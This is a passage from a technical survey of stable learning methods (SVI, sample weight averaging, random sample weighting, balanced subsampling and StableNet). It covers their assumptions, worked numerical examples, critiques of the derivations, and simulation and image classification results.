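4. Learn new weights by minimising the masked loss below, and return to step 2.

$$\sum_{i\ne j}\big(A_{ij}\operatorname{Cov}_w(X_i,X_j)\big)^2$$

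After a fixed number of rounds, SVI keeps the features whose scores exceed a threshold and trains a new model on them.

If two features both have a score of 0.9, their mask is 0.19, and their squared covariance counts for 3.6% of what it would in DWR. The figure is 83% for a pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and 98% for two features with scores of 0.1, so SVI keeps decorrelating the unstable features from each other. This is unnecessary, because unstable features that are jointly independent of the stable ones get zero coefficients however strongly they are correlated with each other.

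The scores measure how useful a feature is in the weighted data, which is only a guide to whether the feature is stable. If the first weights leave an unstable feature useful, it gets a high score, and the next round removes less of its correlation with the stable features. Yu and colleagues have no proof that the rounds converge, but in their simulations the coefficients on the unstable features shrank towards zero.

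#### When sparse selection tolerates leftover correlation

The case for adding a sparsity penalty is that the weights then no longer have to be perfect. Yu and colleagues adapt a known result about Lasso to show this. Applied to the weighted data, their condition is

$$\big|\operatorname{Cov}(V,S)\,\operatorname{Cov}(S)^{-1}\operatorname{sign}(\beta_S)\big|\le 1-\eta$$

for each unstable feature, with some margin $\eta>0$. To check it, one would regress the unstable feature on the stable ones, reverse the sign of each coefficient whose stable feature lowers the outcome, and add the coefficients up. The total must lie strictly between −1 and 1. If it does, and the penalty grows at a suitable rate with the sample, the probability that Lasso selects exactly the stable features approaches 1 exponentially fast.

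With one stable and one unstable feature of equal variance, any correlation below 1 meets the condition. With more features it can be much stricter. Take two stable features with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, one raising the outcome and the other lowering it, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be their correlations with $V$. The condition becomes

$$\frac{|c_1-c_2|}{1-\rho}<1.$$

$c_1$ and $c_2$ can differ by almost 1 if the stable features are uncorrelated, but by less than 0.1 if $\rho=0.9$. The correlations that SVI preserves to save data can therefore make the selection harder.

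The theorem also requires the omitted nonlinear term to be uncorrelated with the linear part of the model, and the proof works only if the term is uncorrelated with the unstable features too. In the three-valued example, $V$ meets the displayed condition because it is uncorrelated with $S$, but it is correlated with the omitted $S^2$. The theorem lets the penalty per example shrink to zero as the sample grows, so Lasso's coefficient on $V$ approaches the least-squares value of 0.4. Sparse selection can compensate for a leftover correlation between $V$ and $S$, but the weights still have to remove the correlation between $V$ and the omitted term.

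A penalty that does not shrink can help here. If the penalty for each feature kept in the model is between 0.16 and 0.5, the best choice is to keep $S$ and drop $V$, because $V$ lowers the training error by only 0.16 and $S$ lowers it by 0.5. But an analyst who tunes the penalty on data like the training data, as Yu and colleagues did, would choose a smaller penalty, which keeps $V$.

#### Results

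The main simulation has ten features, with correlations of 0.9 among the five stable ones and 0.1 among the unstable ones. The outcome is linear except for a product of three stable features. The table gives the Average_Error for a training bias of 2.5.

| Method | 1,000 examples | 1,500 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.435 | 0.411 | 0.428 |
| Sparse selection without weights | 0.498 | 0.435 | 0.471 |
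| DWR | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.421 |
| SVI, one round | 0.374 | 0.388 | 0.380 |
| SVI, all rounds | 0.356 | 0.369 | 0.357 |

With 1,000 examples, neither weighting nor selection did well alone, but one round of both together clearly beat least squares. Further rounds added a smaller gain. With 2,000 examples, SVI had a Stability_Error of 0.013, compared with 0.027 for DWR and 0.084 for least squares.

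SVI kept a much larger effective sample size than DWR. In plots of the weighted correlations, the first rounds weakened the correlations among stable features and later rounds restored much of them, while those between stable and unstable features disappeared. However, the comparison with DWR does not isolate the benefit of a larger effective sample size, because some of SVI's advantage may come from refitting its final model on the selected features without weights. DWR uses the weighted regression itself as its predictor.

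For nonlinear outcomes, SVI uses SRDO's weights and runs only one round, because SRDO shuffles columns and can't easily leave chosen pairs of features correlated. With 25,000 examples and a training bias of 2.2, this version had an Average_Error of 0.126, compared with 0.208 for sparse selection without weights, 0.469 for SRDO, and 0.498 for a neural network trained normally.

When trained on the oldest houses in the King County price data, SVI had the lowest error in four of the five later periods. In a census dataset, Yu and colleagues trained models on white women to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on nine other combinations of race and sex. The methods performed about equally well on the other groups of women. All of them did worse on men, but SVI lost the least accuracy.

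### Averaging several sets of weights

Sample Weight Averaging (SAWA) leaves the weighting method unchanged and runs it ten times from different random starting points. Each example's final weight is the average of its ten weights. Yu and colleagues took the idea from bagging, which averages models trained on random resamples of the data.

Averaging makes the weights more even. If the weights in each run have variance $v$ across the examples, and the weights from any two runs have correlation $c$, the average of $K$ runs has variance

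$$v\left(c+\frac{1-c}{K}\right).$$

Suppose each run has an effective sample size of 10% of the data ($v=9$). Averaging the weights from ten uncorrelated runs would raise it to 53%, but ten runs correlated at 0.5 would raise it only to 17%. The runs therefore need to produce different weights. DWR makes this possible because many sets of weights satisfy its conditions.

The same reasoning applies to the error in the weights. Yu and colleagues show that the expected squared error of the averaged weights is

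$$\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{K}\,\text{variance}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\text{covariance},$$

where the covariance is between the errors of two runs. Averaging does nothing about bias. Since all ten runs use the same training data, it also cannot remove errors that come from an unusual sample, which every run shares.

#### What averaging does to independence

Averaging sets of weights that each make the features independent can make the features dependent again. Suppose two features each take the values −1 and +1. One set of weights makes them independent with means of 0.5, and another makes them independent with means of −0.5. Under the averaged weights, both features have a mean of 0 but their covariance is 0.25, so they tend to be high or low together.

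Yu and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by using the stricter version of DWR, which also fixes every weighted mean at zero. Its conditions are all linear in the weights, so any average of solutions is also a solution. Averaging preserves zero covariance but not full independence. For example, if one set of weights makes both features vary widely and another makes both vary little, the sizes of the two features become dependent under the averaged weights.

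SRDO has a single correct answer, the density ratio, so averaging estimates of it does not create this problem. Yu and colleagues prove that averaging is valid for a version of SRDO whose weights are a linear function of its parameters. For the neural networks they use, the argument relies on an approximation that holds for very wide networks.

#### Results

The table shows the Average_Error with and without averaging. In the "stable only" rows, the stable features have correlations of 0.9 and the training bias is 2.1. In the "both groups" rows, the correlations are 0.7 within each group and the bias is 2.5.

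| Correlated features | Examples | Least squares | DWR | DWR, averaged | SRDO | SRDO, averaged | SVI | SVI, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable only | 1,000 | 0.393 | 0.600 | 0.507 | 0.405 | 0.392 | 0.376 | 0.359 |
| Stable only | 15,000 | 0.382 | 0.391 | 0.375 | 0.428 | 0.418 | 0.409 | 0.340 |
| Both groups | 1,000 | 0.602 | 0.861 | 0.853 | 0.488 | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.653 |
| Both groups | 2,000 | 0.602 | 0.682 | 0.563 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.458 | 0.439 |

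Averaging the weights lowered the error in every case, but often not by enough to fix a method that was doing badly. With 1,000 examples, averaged DWR was still much worse than least squares. SVI also did worse than least squares when data were scarce and the unstable features were strongly correlated with each other, which is consistent with its tendency to decorrelate them.

Averaging reduced error most when outcomes were nonlinear. With 25,000 examples and a bias of 2.2, it reduced SRDO's error from 0.469 to 0.201, still above the 0.126 that SVI reached without averaging.

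Yu and colleagues compared SAWA with two other forms of averaging. Averaging the weights along a single training run barely changed them, because successive versions were nearly identical. Averaging the regression coefficients from several runs worked better, but not as well as averaging the weights. Gains became negligible beyond ten runs. SAWA also improved most results on real data, which included five prediction tasks from US census surveys. In those tasks, the models learned from Alabama or South Carolina and were tested on the other states.

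### Averaging weights across similar examples

A different kind of averaging helps when the analyst has unlabelled examples from the target environment and can use importance weighting. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, learn a short representation $R(X)$ that keeps everything the features reveal about the outcome. They then estimate the density ratio for the representation instead of the full list of features. If $r(x)$ is the original ratio, the new weight is its average over training examples with the same representation:

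$$r_R(u)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{tr}}\big[r(X)\mid R(X)=u\big].$$

Suppose the target photographs are darker than the training ones, and brightness is unrelated to which animal they show. Ordinary importance weighting gives dark training photographs more weight, which makes the weights less even without improving the classifier. Averaging the weights over photographs that differ only in brightness removes the variation due to brightness.

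Jiao and colleagues measure the benefit of averaging the weights by the excess risk, the gap between a predictor's expected loss in the target environment and the lowest possible loss. For a fixed representation that loses no relevant information and a model with a fixed number of parameters, they prove that averaging strictly reduces the leading term of the excess risk, provided it removes variation that affects the fit. With $n$ training samples, $p$ features, a $d$-dimensional representation and relations of smoothness $\beta$, their bound for neural networks improves from roughly $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+p)}$ to $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. For $\beta=2$, $p=20$ and $d=3$, halving the bound then takes about 11 rather than 4,000 times as much data. In experiments on six datasets, combining the representation with averaged weights gave the highest mean accuracy of four variants.

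Stable learning cannot directly use this result. Even if an analyst knew that $S$ was a sufficient representation, averaging the independence weights over all examples with the same $S$ would remove their effect. In the three-valued example, 90% of the examples at each value of $S$ have a weight of 0.56 and 10% have a weight of 5, so the average is 1 everywhere. The same holds for any weights that make $S$ and $V$ independent without changing the distribution of either. Differences in weight between examples with the same $S$ are wasteful when the target is known and $S$ has been found, but when $S$ has not been found, they are needed to separate it from $V$.

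### Learning across many random weightings

Random Sample Weighting (RSW), proposed in *Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023), generates many random sets of weights from one dataset instead of looking for weights that make the features independent. It treats each weighted version of the dataset as an artificial environment. Because the weights depend only on the features, they leave $P(Y\mid X)$ unchanged but can alter the relation between $V$ and the outcome. RSW then looks for a model that works in all the versions, as invariant learning does with real environments.

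In the three-valued example, suppose the weights reduce the share of examples in which $V$ matches $S^2$ from 90% to 70%. The coefficient on $V$ then falls from 0.4 to 0.2, while the coefficient on $S$ can stay at 1. A method that penalises unstable coefficients would therefore favour $S$ over $V$.

At each training step, RSW draws new weighting functions and computes the model's loss on each weighted dataset. It also penalizes the size of the loss's gradient in each dataset. This gradient is zero when the coefficients are best for that dataset, so a small penalty means the same coefficients are nearly best for all of them. Another penalty limits the number of features, as in SVI. Drawing new weights at every step prevents the model from adapting to a few draws in which $V$ happens to look stable.

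He and colleagues prove for one stable and one unstable feature that the coefficient on $V$ varies more than the coefficient on $S$ under random weights. They assume that the weights keep the features' variances and covariance fixed, and that the omitted term's correlation with $V$ varies more than its correlation with $S$. The second assumption does nearly all the work. If $a$ is the variance of the omitted term's correlation with $S$, $b$ is the same for $V$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standardised features, the variances of the coefficients differ by

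$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_V)-\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_S)=\frac{b-a}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The result therefore holds exactly when $b>a$, and random weights do not guarantee this condition. A stable feature with a curved effect also gets different coefficients when the weights favour different parts of its range. He and colleagues say that ordinary weighting functions work well in practice without careful design.

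They tested the method on 1,000 training examples with ten features and an outcome that included the output of a small neural network. The table gives the mean squared error over ten test environments. The "Inferred environments" row is for Environment Inference for Invariant Learning, the strongest of the existing methods in the ten-feature setting with a bias of 2.

| Method | Ten features, average | Ten features, worst environment | Thirty features, average |
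|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.577 | 1.153 | 0.588 |
| DWR | 0.517 | 0.920 | 0.557 |
| SRDO | 0.594 | 1.193 | 0.588 |
| Inferred environments | 0.476 | 0.644 | 0.415 |
| RSW | 0.423 | 0.591 | 0.416 |

RSW clearly led with ten features but only matched the method based on inferred environments with thirty. It beat DWR and SRDO by a wide margin in both settings. He and colleagues attribute their weak results to the difficulty of finding suitable weights in a finite sample, especially with many features. On the house-price data, RSW's advantage was greatest in the period where predictions were worst.

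### Selecting a balanced subset

Experimenters who control their own data avoid correlated factors by planning which combinations to test. A full factorial design tests every combination equally often. A fractional factorial design tests only some of them, chosen so that small groups of factors remain balanced. *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* (Kuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a fractional factorial design as a template for choosing examples from existing data.

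In a design of resolution $R$, every combination of values appears equally often in any $R-1$ columns. Resolution 3 balances only pairs, so it has the same weakness as the global balancing loss when the outcome is 1 if exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. It can even make the problem worse. In a subset where $(A,B,V)$ takes the values $(0,0,0)$, $(0,1,1)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,1,0)$, every pair is balanced, but $V$ perfectly predicts that outcome.

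Kuang and colleagues use a resolution-5 design with 128 rows for ten yes-or-no features. Any four features are jointly independent in this design, and each of their 16 combinations appears eight times. They prove that a subset that exactly matches the design balances every feature against the others and against products of two or three others. Such a subset therefore removes spurious correlations that come from an omitted product of up to three features.

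The algorithm looks for one training example to match each row of the template and skips rows that have no match. It then reorders the template's columns and tries again, keeping the subset with the least remaining imbalance. Ten columns can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, though the search stops early if it finds a perfect match. The final step is an ordinary unweighted regression on the subset.

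This procedure discards most of the data. Using 128 of 2,000 examples makes the error from noise about four times as large as weighting all of them equally. The algorithm could recover some precision by keeping all the examples that match a row and dividing the row's weight among them.

Matching also becomes impractical as the number of features grows. If 2,000 examples were spread at random over all combinations of feature values, a given row would have an 86% chance of a match if there were ten features and a 0.2% chance if there were twenty. Selection bias makes some combinations even rarer. Matching also requires converting features with more than two values to yes or no, which loses information.

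In a simulation with an omitted product of two stable features, global balancing removed the correlation between $V$ and the stable features but not between $V$ and the product. Selecting a balanced subset removed both correlations, and regression on that subset gave more accurate coefficients and steadier errors. The simulation had little noise, which favours a method that uses little data.

Kuang and colleagues also predicted the severity of Parkinson's symptoms from voice recordings of 42 patients. They trained on 21 patients and tested on the other 21, in three groups of seven. The balanced-subset method did about as well as least squares on the training group and best on the other three. The results followed the same pattern across age groups in the WeChat advertising data.

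### Choosing among the methods

| Method | Main assumption | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD | Harmful correlations change between the recorded environments | Feature data from several environments | Outcomes from one source, but features from several |
| SVI | The first weights already make unstable features less useful, and these are not strongly correlated with each other | Several rounds of DWR, one after another | Strongly correlated stable features and a modest sample |
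| SAWA | The underlying method is right on average, and its runs differ | About ten times the computation, which can run in parallel | An addition to DWR, SRDO or SVI |
| RSW | Random weights disturb the coefficients of unstable features more than those of stable ones | Many weighted losses at every training step | Independence weights that are too hard to learn |
| Balanced subset | The data contain most combinations in the template | Most of the examples | About ten yes-or-no features, plenty of data and little noise |

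Error figures for different methods can be compared only within one simulation, because the simulations differ in their outcomes, noise and selection. In the linear tests by Yu and colleagues, SVI with averaged weights had the lowest Average_Error when only the stable features were strongly correlated. When the unstable features were strongly correlated too, SRDO with averaged weights was best with 1,000 examples and SVI with averaged weights was best with 2,000. An analyst who does not know which features are stable cannot tell which case applies, but strong correlations throughout a small dataset are a reason to prefer SRDO.

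## Decorrelating the features of a deep network

Most of the methods so far start from a table whose columns have fixed meanings, such as age or floor area. But the same pixel may show a dog's ear in one photograph and a wave in another, so making pixels independent would not separate dogs from water. A deep network computes more useful features from the pixels. Zhang and colleagues write $Z=f(X)$ for these features, the network's representation of the image, and $g$ for the final part of the network, which predicts the label from $Z$. Their method, StableNet, chooses weights for the training images that make the coordinates of $Z$ as independent as possible.

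Features learned by a deep network are harder to decorrelate. They change throughout training, so weights that balance them at one step may not balance them at the next. They can also depend on each other nonlinearly, so removing covariances is not enough to make them independent. Finally, a network trains on small batches of images, but DWR adjusts the weights of all examples together, which Zhang and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for deep networks.

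### The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion

Two variables $A$ and $B$ are independent exactly when

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(u(A),v(B)\big)=0\quad\text{for all bounded functions }u\text{ and }v.$$

Ordinary covariance checks only $u(A)=A$ and $v(B)=B$. Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring statistical dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt norms*, introduced a measure that covers a large family of functions, the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). If $u_1,u_2,\dots$ and $v_1,v_2,\dots$ are suitable building blocks for these functions, then

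$$\text{HSIC}(A,B)=\sum_i\sum_j\operatorname{Cov}\big(u_i(A),v_j(B)\big)^2.$$

The family depends on the kernel, a function that measures how similar two values are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(a,a')=e^{-(a-a')^2/2}$, which is 1 when the two values are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With this kernel, HSIC is zero only if $A$ and $B$ are independent.

The sum has infinitely many terms, but an estimate from $n$ examples needs only the kernel values:

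$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\tilde k(A_i,A_j)\,\tilde k(B_i,B_j).$$

Here $\tilde k$ is the kernel value, adjusted so that every row and column of the $n\times n$ table averages zero. The estimate is large when examples with similar values of $A$ also tend to have similar values of $B$.

The drawback is the size of the table. With 10,000 images, each variable has 100 million kernel values. *Large-Scale Kernel Methods for Independence Testing* (Zhang, Filippi and colleagues, 2016) describes computation that grows with the square of the sample size as prohibitive for many applications. The StableNet paper rejects exact HSIC for the same reason.

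### Random Fourier features

Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, found a way to approximate a kernel without comparing every pair of examples. They use random Fourier features, which are cosines with a random frequency $\omega$ and a random phase $\phi$:

$$u(a)=\sqrt2\cos(\omega a+\phi),\qquad \omega\sim N(0,1),\quad \phi\sim\text{Uniform}(0,2\pi).$$

For two values $a$ and $a'$,

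$$u(a)\,u(a')=\cos\big(\omega(a-a')\big)+\cos\big(\omega(a+a')+2\phi\big).$$

Averaging over the phase removes the term on the right. Averaging the remaining term over normally distributed frequencies gives the Gaussian kernel $e^{-(a-a')^2/2}$. The average product over many random cosines therefore approximates this kernel. Other kernels that depend only on $a-a'$ require other distributions of frequencies.

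The same argument applies to HSIC. The squared covariance between a random cosine of $A$ and a random cosine of $B$ equals HSIC on average. StableNet uses five cosines for each variable, which have 25 covariances between them, and adds up the squares:

$$I_{AB}=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\operatorname{Cov}\big(u_i(A),v_j(B)\big)^2.$$

This is the squared Frobenius norm of the $5\times5$ cross-covariance matrix, which is the sum of its squared entries. Comparing two variables across 10,000 images takes 100,000 cosine values instead of 200 million kernel values. *Sensitivity Maps of the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2016) uses the same construction and emphasises that it avoids storing the kernel table.

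Five cosines are too few to approximate the kernel well. For a version with paired sines and cosines, Rahimi and Recht's bound requires about 740 random frequencies to estimate one kernel value to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Their experiments used between 50 and 5,000. Zhang and colleagues say that five are enough in practice, citing Strobl, Zhang and Visweswaran's *Approximate Kernel-based Conditional Independence Tests for Fast Non-Parametric Causal Discovery* (2017), which tests whether two variables are independent once others are known. According to *Fourier Feature Methods for Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026), a common implementation uses five features for the variables under test but 100 for the others. The 2026 paper's own test uses ten and 50, respectively.

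An independence test's task is also easier than StableNet's, because the test only checks whether fixed data contain some dependence, whereas StableNet adjusts the weights to make the 25 covariances small. The adjusted weights could do this and still leave a dependence that those cosines don't detect. Drawing new cosines at every step would reduce this risk.

### A dependence that covariance misses

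In the three-valued example, $V$ usually indicates whether $S$ is nonzero, but the two have zero covariance, so DWR leaves the weights equal. To show what the cosines add, the table applies one to each variable: $u(S)=\sqrt2\cos(2S)$ and $v(V)=\sqrt2\cos(V+3\pi/2)$, which equals $\sqrt2\sin V$.

| $S$ | $V$ | Share | $u(S)$ | $v(V)$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero | +1 | 45% | −0.59 | 1.19 | −0.70 |
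| Nonzero | −1 | 5% | −0.59 | −1.19 | 0.70 |
| Zero | +1 | 5% | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.68 |
| Zero | −1 | 45% | 1.41 | −1.19 | −1.68 |

Since $v(V)$ averages zero, the covariance is the average product, −0.95. The cosine detects the dependence because it has the same value at $S=-1$ and $S=+1$ and a different value at zero, much like $S^2$. With SRDO's ideal weights, each row counts for a quarter of the data and the covariance is zero.

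The dependence can go undetected if the random phase is unlucky. With $\phi=\pi/2$, the cosine of $S$ becomes a sine, which has opposite values at −1 and +1, and its covariance with any function of $V$ is zero. Using several cosines protects against this, but the result still varies a lot. In this example, $I_{SV}$ averages 0.61 over random draws of five cosines per variable, with a standard deviation of about 0.84.

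The scale of the features also matters. Most frequencies are between −2 and 2, so a cosine is almost a straight line over a range much shorter than 1. Its covariances then mainly reflect linear dependence. If $S$ took the values 0, +0.1 and −0.1, the average $I_{SV}$ would be almost 5,000 times smaller, although $S$ and $V$ would be just as dependent as before.

### The StableNet algorithm

StableNet learns the weights one batch at a time. To take account of the rest of the training data, it also keeps $k$ groups of features and weights that summarise earlier batches. For each new batch of $b$ images, the algorithm has five steps:

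1. Pass the images through the network to compute their features, $Z_L$.
2. Combine these with the stored features, $Z_{G1},\dots,Z_{Gk}$, to form a table with $(k+1)b$ rows.
3. Hold the network and the stored weights fixed, and adjust the current batch's weights by gradient descent to minimise the total dependence between coordinates, $\sum_{i<j}I_{Z_iZ_j}$, over all the rows. The weights are non-negative and average 1, and a penalty discourages large ones.
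4. Multiply each image's classification loss by its weight, and use the weighted loss to update both $f$ and $g$.
5. Update each stored group with a moving average:

$$Z'_{G}=\alpha Z_{G}+(1-\alpha)Z_L,\qquad w'_{G}=\alpha w_{G}+(1-\alpha)w_L.$$

Each group has its own $\alpha$. A value near 1 makes the group retain information from many past batches, and a value near 0 makes it resemble the latest batch. Storage depends on $k$ and $b$ but not on the size of the dataset.

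A batch's weights apply to a single training step. In a later pass through the data, the same image gets a new weight that depends partly on the other images in its batch. Step 3 does not use the labels, so they affect the weights only indirectly, by shaping the features through step 4. This is an advantage over CRLR and DWR, whose weights also depend on how well the model predicts each example.

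StableNet uses the measured dependence only to adjust the sample weights. Step 3 does not change the network to reduce this dependence, and step 4 trains the network only to classify the weighted images. StableNet also balances only the final representation, whereas Fei, Luo and colleagues apply their method at two levels of a recommender network, using a weighted HSIC loss with random Fourier features.

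StableNet uses the sample weights only during training, so classifying a new image takes the same amount of computation as it would with a normally trained network. The weights can therefore help only by changing the parameters the network learns, and they are not guaranteed to do so when the network is large enough to fit every training example.

The algorithm can reduce the total dependence between coordinates but generally cannot remove it, because there are far more covariances than weights. ResNet-18, a standard image network that Zhang and colleagues use in most of their experiments, has a final representation with 512 coordinates. These form 130,816 pairs with 25 covariances each, or about 3.3 million in total, while a batch of 128 images has only 128 weights to adjust. Zhang and colleagues also consider measuring dependence on a random selection of coordinates, which reduces the computation.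 Their smaller network for images of digits has 16 coordinates, and so 120 pairs.

### Weighting before taking the covariance

The formula for the weighted covariance in the StableNet paper, Equation 6, does not give the covariance under the weighted distribution. It multiplies both $u(A)$ and $v(B)$ by the sample weight and then takes the ordinary covariance of the results. With unlimited data, this gives

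$$\mathbb{E}[w^2\,u(A)\,v(B)]-\mathbb{E}[w\,u(A)]\,\mathbb{E}[w\,v(B)],$$

whereas the covariance under the weighted distribution is

$$\mathbb{E}[w\,u(A)\,v(B)]-\mathbb{E}[w\,u(A)]\,\mathbb{E}[w\,v(B)].$$

Equation 6 and the true weighted covariance agree when every weight is 1, but they can differ greatly when the weights are uneven. With SRDO's ideal weights for the three-valued example, 0.56 where $V$ is correct and 5 elsewhere, the true weighted covariance between the two cosines in the table is zero. Equation 6 gives 2.65, which is further from zero than the −0.95 it gives for equal weights. An algorithm that minimised the square of Equation 6 would therefore choose equal weights over the correct ones.

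If the weights depend only on whether $V$ is correct, Equation 6 reaches zero for this pair of cosines when samples with a correct $V$ get a weight of 0.83 and the rest get 2.5. This would lower the share of the data in which $V$ is correct from 90% to 75%, but independence requires 50%. A linear regression of $Y=S+S^2$ on the weighted data would therefore give $V$ a coefficient of 0.25 instead of zero.

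The formula also discourages uneven weights in general. If $A$ and $B$ are independent and the weights are unrelated to either, Equation 6 should give zero but instead gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(w)\,\mathbb{E}[u(A)]\,\mathbb{E}[v(B)].$$

Anyone implementing the method should apply the weight once to each product, as in the true weighted covariance.

### Independence in pairs only

Even a perfect measure of dependence between two features would not show whether all the features are jointly independent. In the earlier exclusive-or example, $V$ predicts the outcome, but every pair of the features $A$, $B$ and $V$ is independent, so StableNet's loss is zero with equal weights, however many cosines it uses.

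A deep network can partly avoid this problem because it computes its own features. If one coordinate indicates that exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is present, its correlation with $V$ is 0.6, which the pairwise loss detects. But the network has to learn this combination before the sample weights can respond to it, and it is less likely to learn it if $V$ already predicts the label well.

HSIC can also measure dependence between groups of variables, as Zhang, Filippi and colleagues point out. A stricter version of StableNet could therefore compare each coordinate with all the others together, using cosines of random combinations of the others. If every coordinate were independent of all the others together, the coordinates would be jointly independent. However, the number of cosines in Rahimi and Recht's guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables in the group, so five would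 be even less adequate for a group of 511.

### Coordinates that mix object and background

The theory of stable learning assumes that each feature is either stable or unstable. But a coordinate of a learned representation can be both, for example by responding to both dogs and water. Reweighting the samples can change how often that coordinate is high when other coordinates are high, but it cannot separate the coordinate's response to dogs from its response to water.

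The object and background can remain correlated even when the coordinates are fully independent. For example, a representation of the 100 photographs from the introduction could have one coordinate for the background and another for whether the animal is in its usual setting (water for dogs, land for cats).

| Photograph | Number | Background coordinate | Usual-setting coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
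| Dog in water | 40 | +1 | +1 |
| Dog on land | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| Cat in water | 10 | +1 | −1 |
| Cat on land | 40 | −1 | +1 |

Of the 50 photographs with water, 80% show the usual setting, and the same is true of the 50 on land. The two coordinates are therefore independent, and equal weights give a loss of zero, even though most dogs are in water. A linear final layer cannot multiply the coordinates to recover the animal, so it uses the background alone. It classifies 80% of these photographs correctly, and 20% of the reversed test set.

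The weights from the introduction, 0.625 for usual settings and 2.5 for unusual ones, would make the background useless and encourage the network to learn a better feature. But the two coordinates are independent under both these weights and equal weights, so StableNet's loss is the same for both. Its penalty on large weights then favours equal weights.

A real network is unlikely to learn exactly these coordinates, since the usual-setting coordinate does not help a linear layer. But the same thing happens in a simpler case, where a score for the animal and a score for the background are jointly normal with equal variance. Their sum and difference are then independent, however strongly the scores are correlated, so a representation made of the sum and difference would need no reweighting under StableNet's loss.

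One response is to train the network so that each coordinate represents a separate factor, an aim known as disentanglement. Zhang and colleagues say that StableNet does not aim for this, and it reweights the data without forcing new meanings on the features. They also tried models based on the variational autoencoder, a standard method for disentanglement, but none outperformed an ordinary ResNet-18 in any of their experimental settings. Weighted training may still lead the network towards cleaner features by making the background less useful for predicting the label, but the method does not guarantee this.

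*Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) raises a related concern that random Fourier features can scatter the information that distinguishes the classes across many dimensions. Its method therefore balances decorrelation against keeping the classes distinct. StableNet's classifier avoids this problem because it receives the original features. StableNet uses the random Fourier features only to learn the sample weights.

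### Features that change during training

The proofs for weighted regression assume fixed features and a single set of weights. In StableNet, each training step changes the features that the weights have just balanced. Small steps limit the mismatch within a batch, but there is no proof that training converges to features that are both useful and independent. The features may also have little meaning at the start of training. Zhang and colleagues start from random network parameters for one image collection, so the first weights balance essentially arbitrary features. For two others, they start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

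The stored features also become outdated because earlier versions of the network produced them. A coordinate that responded to grass when the algorithm stored it may respond to fur by the time the algorithm uses it again. A shorter memory reduces this mismatch but covers fewer images.

The moving average has a more basic weakness, which would remain even if the network stopped changing. Row 1 of the store averages the first image of the current batch with the unrelated first images of earlier batches. Averages of many unrelated images are close to normally distributed, which hides nonlinear dependence. In the three-valued example, the correlation between $S^2$ and $V$ is 0.8, but after many unrelated batches with $\alpha=0.9$, the same correlation computed from the stored averages is only about 0.18.

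Averaging the weights separately from the features causes a further loss. Suppose two coordinates have mean zero and a linear correlation, and the weights in every batch remove that correlation completely without changing the means. With $\alpha=0.9$, the weighted covariance between the stored averages is still 93% of its unweighted value, so very little of the earlier decorrelation remains in the store. With $\alpha$ near 0, both effects are small, but the store contains little more than the latest batch.

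Zhang and colleagues say in the notes to their *StableNet* code that several settings need careful tuning and that their effect can vary with the task, the hardware and the random seed. They also warn that applying the method directly in another context may give different results. Tuning on held-out images from the training sources is as unreliable here as it is for DWR.

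## Results on image classification

StableNet clearly outperformed ordinary training in the tests that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021. Those tests used small networks, and the gains were smaller in a later comparison with larger networks and more data.

### The datasets and the four settings

Each dataset divides its images into domains, which are environments such as a drawing style or a background.

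| Dataset | Categories | Domains | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Seven, including dogs, guitars and houses | Photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches | ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet |
| VLCS | Five | Four photo collections: PASCAL VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech and Sun | ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet |
| MNIST-M | Ten handwritten digits | 200 background pictures | Four convolutional layers |
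| NICO | 19 kinds of animals and vehicles | Ten contexts per category, such as "on grass" or "running" | ResNet-18 with random starting parameters |

Zhang and colleagues used these datasets in four settings, from the easiest to the hardest:

- In the classic setting, the network learns from three domains of comparable size, and the test images come from the fourth.
- In the unbalanced setting, one training domain is several times as large as each of the others, usually five times. Every domain has the same proportion of each category.
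- In the flexible setting, the largest training domain and the test domain also vary by category. In PACS, for example, the network learns dogs mostly from cartoons and giraffes mostly from photos, and the test shows sketches of both.
- In the adversarial setting, each MNIST-M digit appears mostly on one background in training. At test time, a different digit appears on that background.

### Results from 2021

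The table gives accuracy in percent. Among the competing methods, RSC trains the network while suppressing the features it relies on most. DG-MMLD clusters the images into domains, and JiGen trains the network to solve jigsaw puzzles made from the images as well as to classify them.

| Test | Ordinary training | Best competing method | StableNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, classic | 79.90 | 85.15 (RSC) | 84.69 |
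| PACS, unbalanced | 72.93 | 76.06 (RSC) | 79.66 |
| VLCS, classic | 72.48 | 76.18 (DG-MMLD) | 77.65 |
| VLCS, unbalanced | 61.54 | 64.54 (JiGen) | 67.99 |
| NICO, flexible | 51.71 | 57.59 (RSC) | 59.76 |
| MNIST-M, 95% of each digit on one background | 66.11 | 71.39 (DG-MMLD) | 75.46 |

StableNet beat ordinary training by about 5 to 9 percentage points in these tests. Its lead over the best competing method was smaller, and on classic PACS StableNet scored slightly below RSC.

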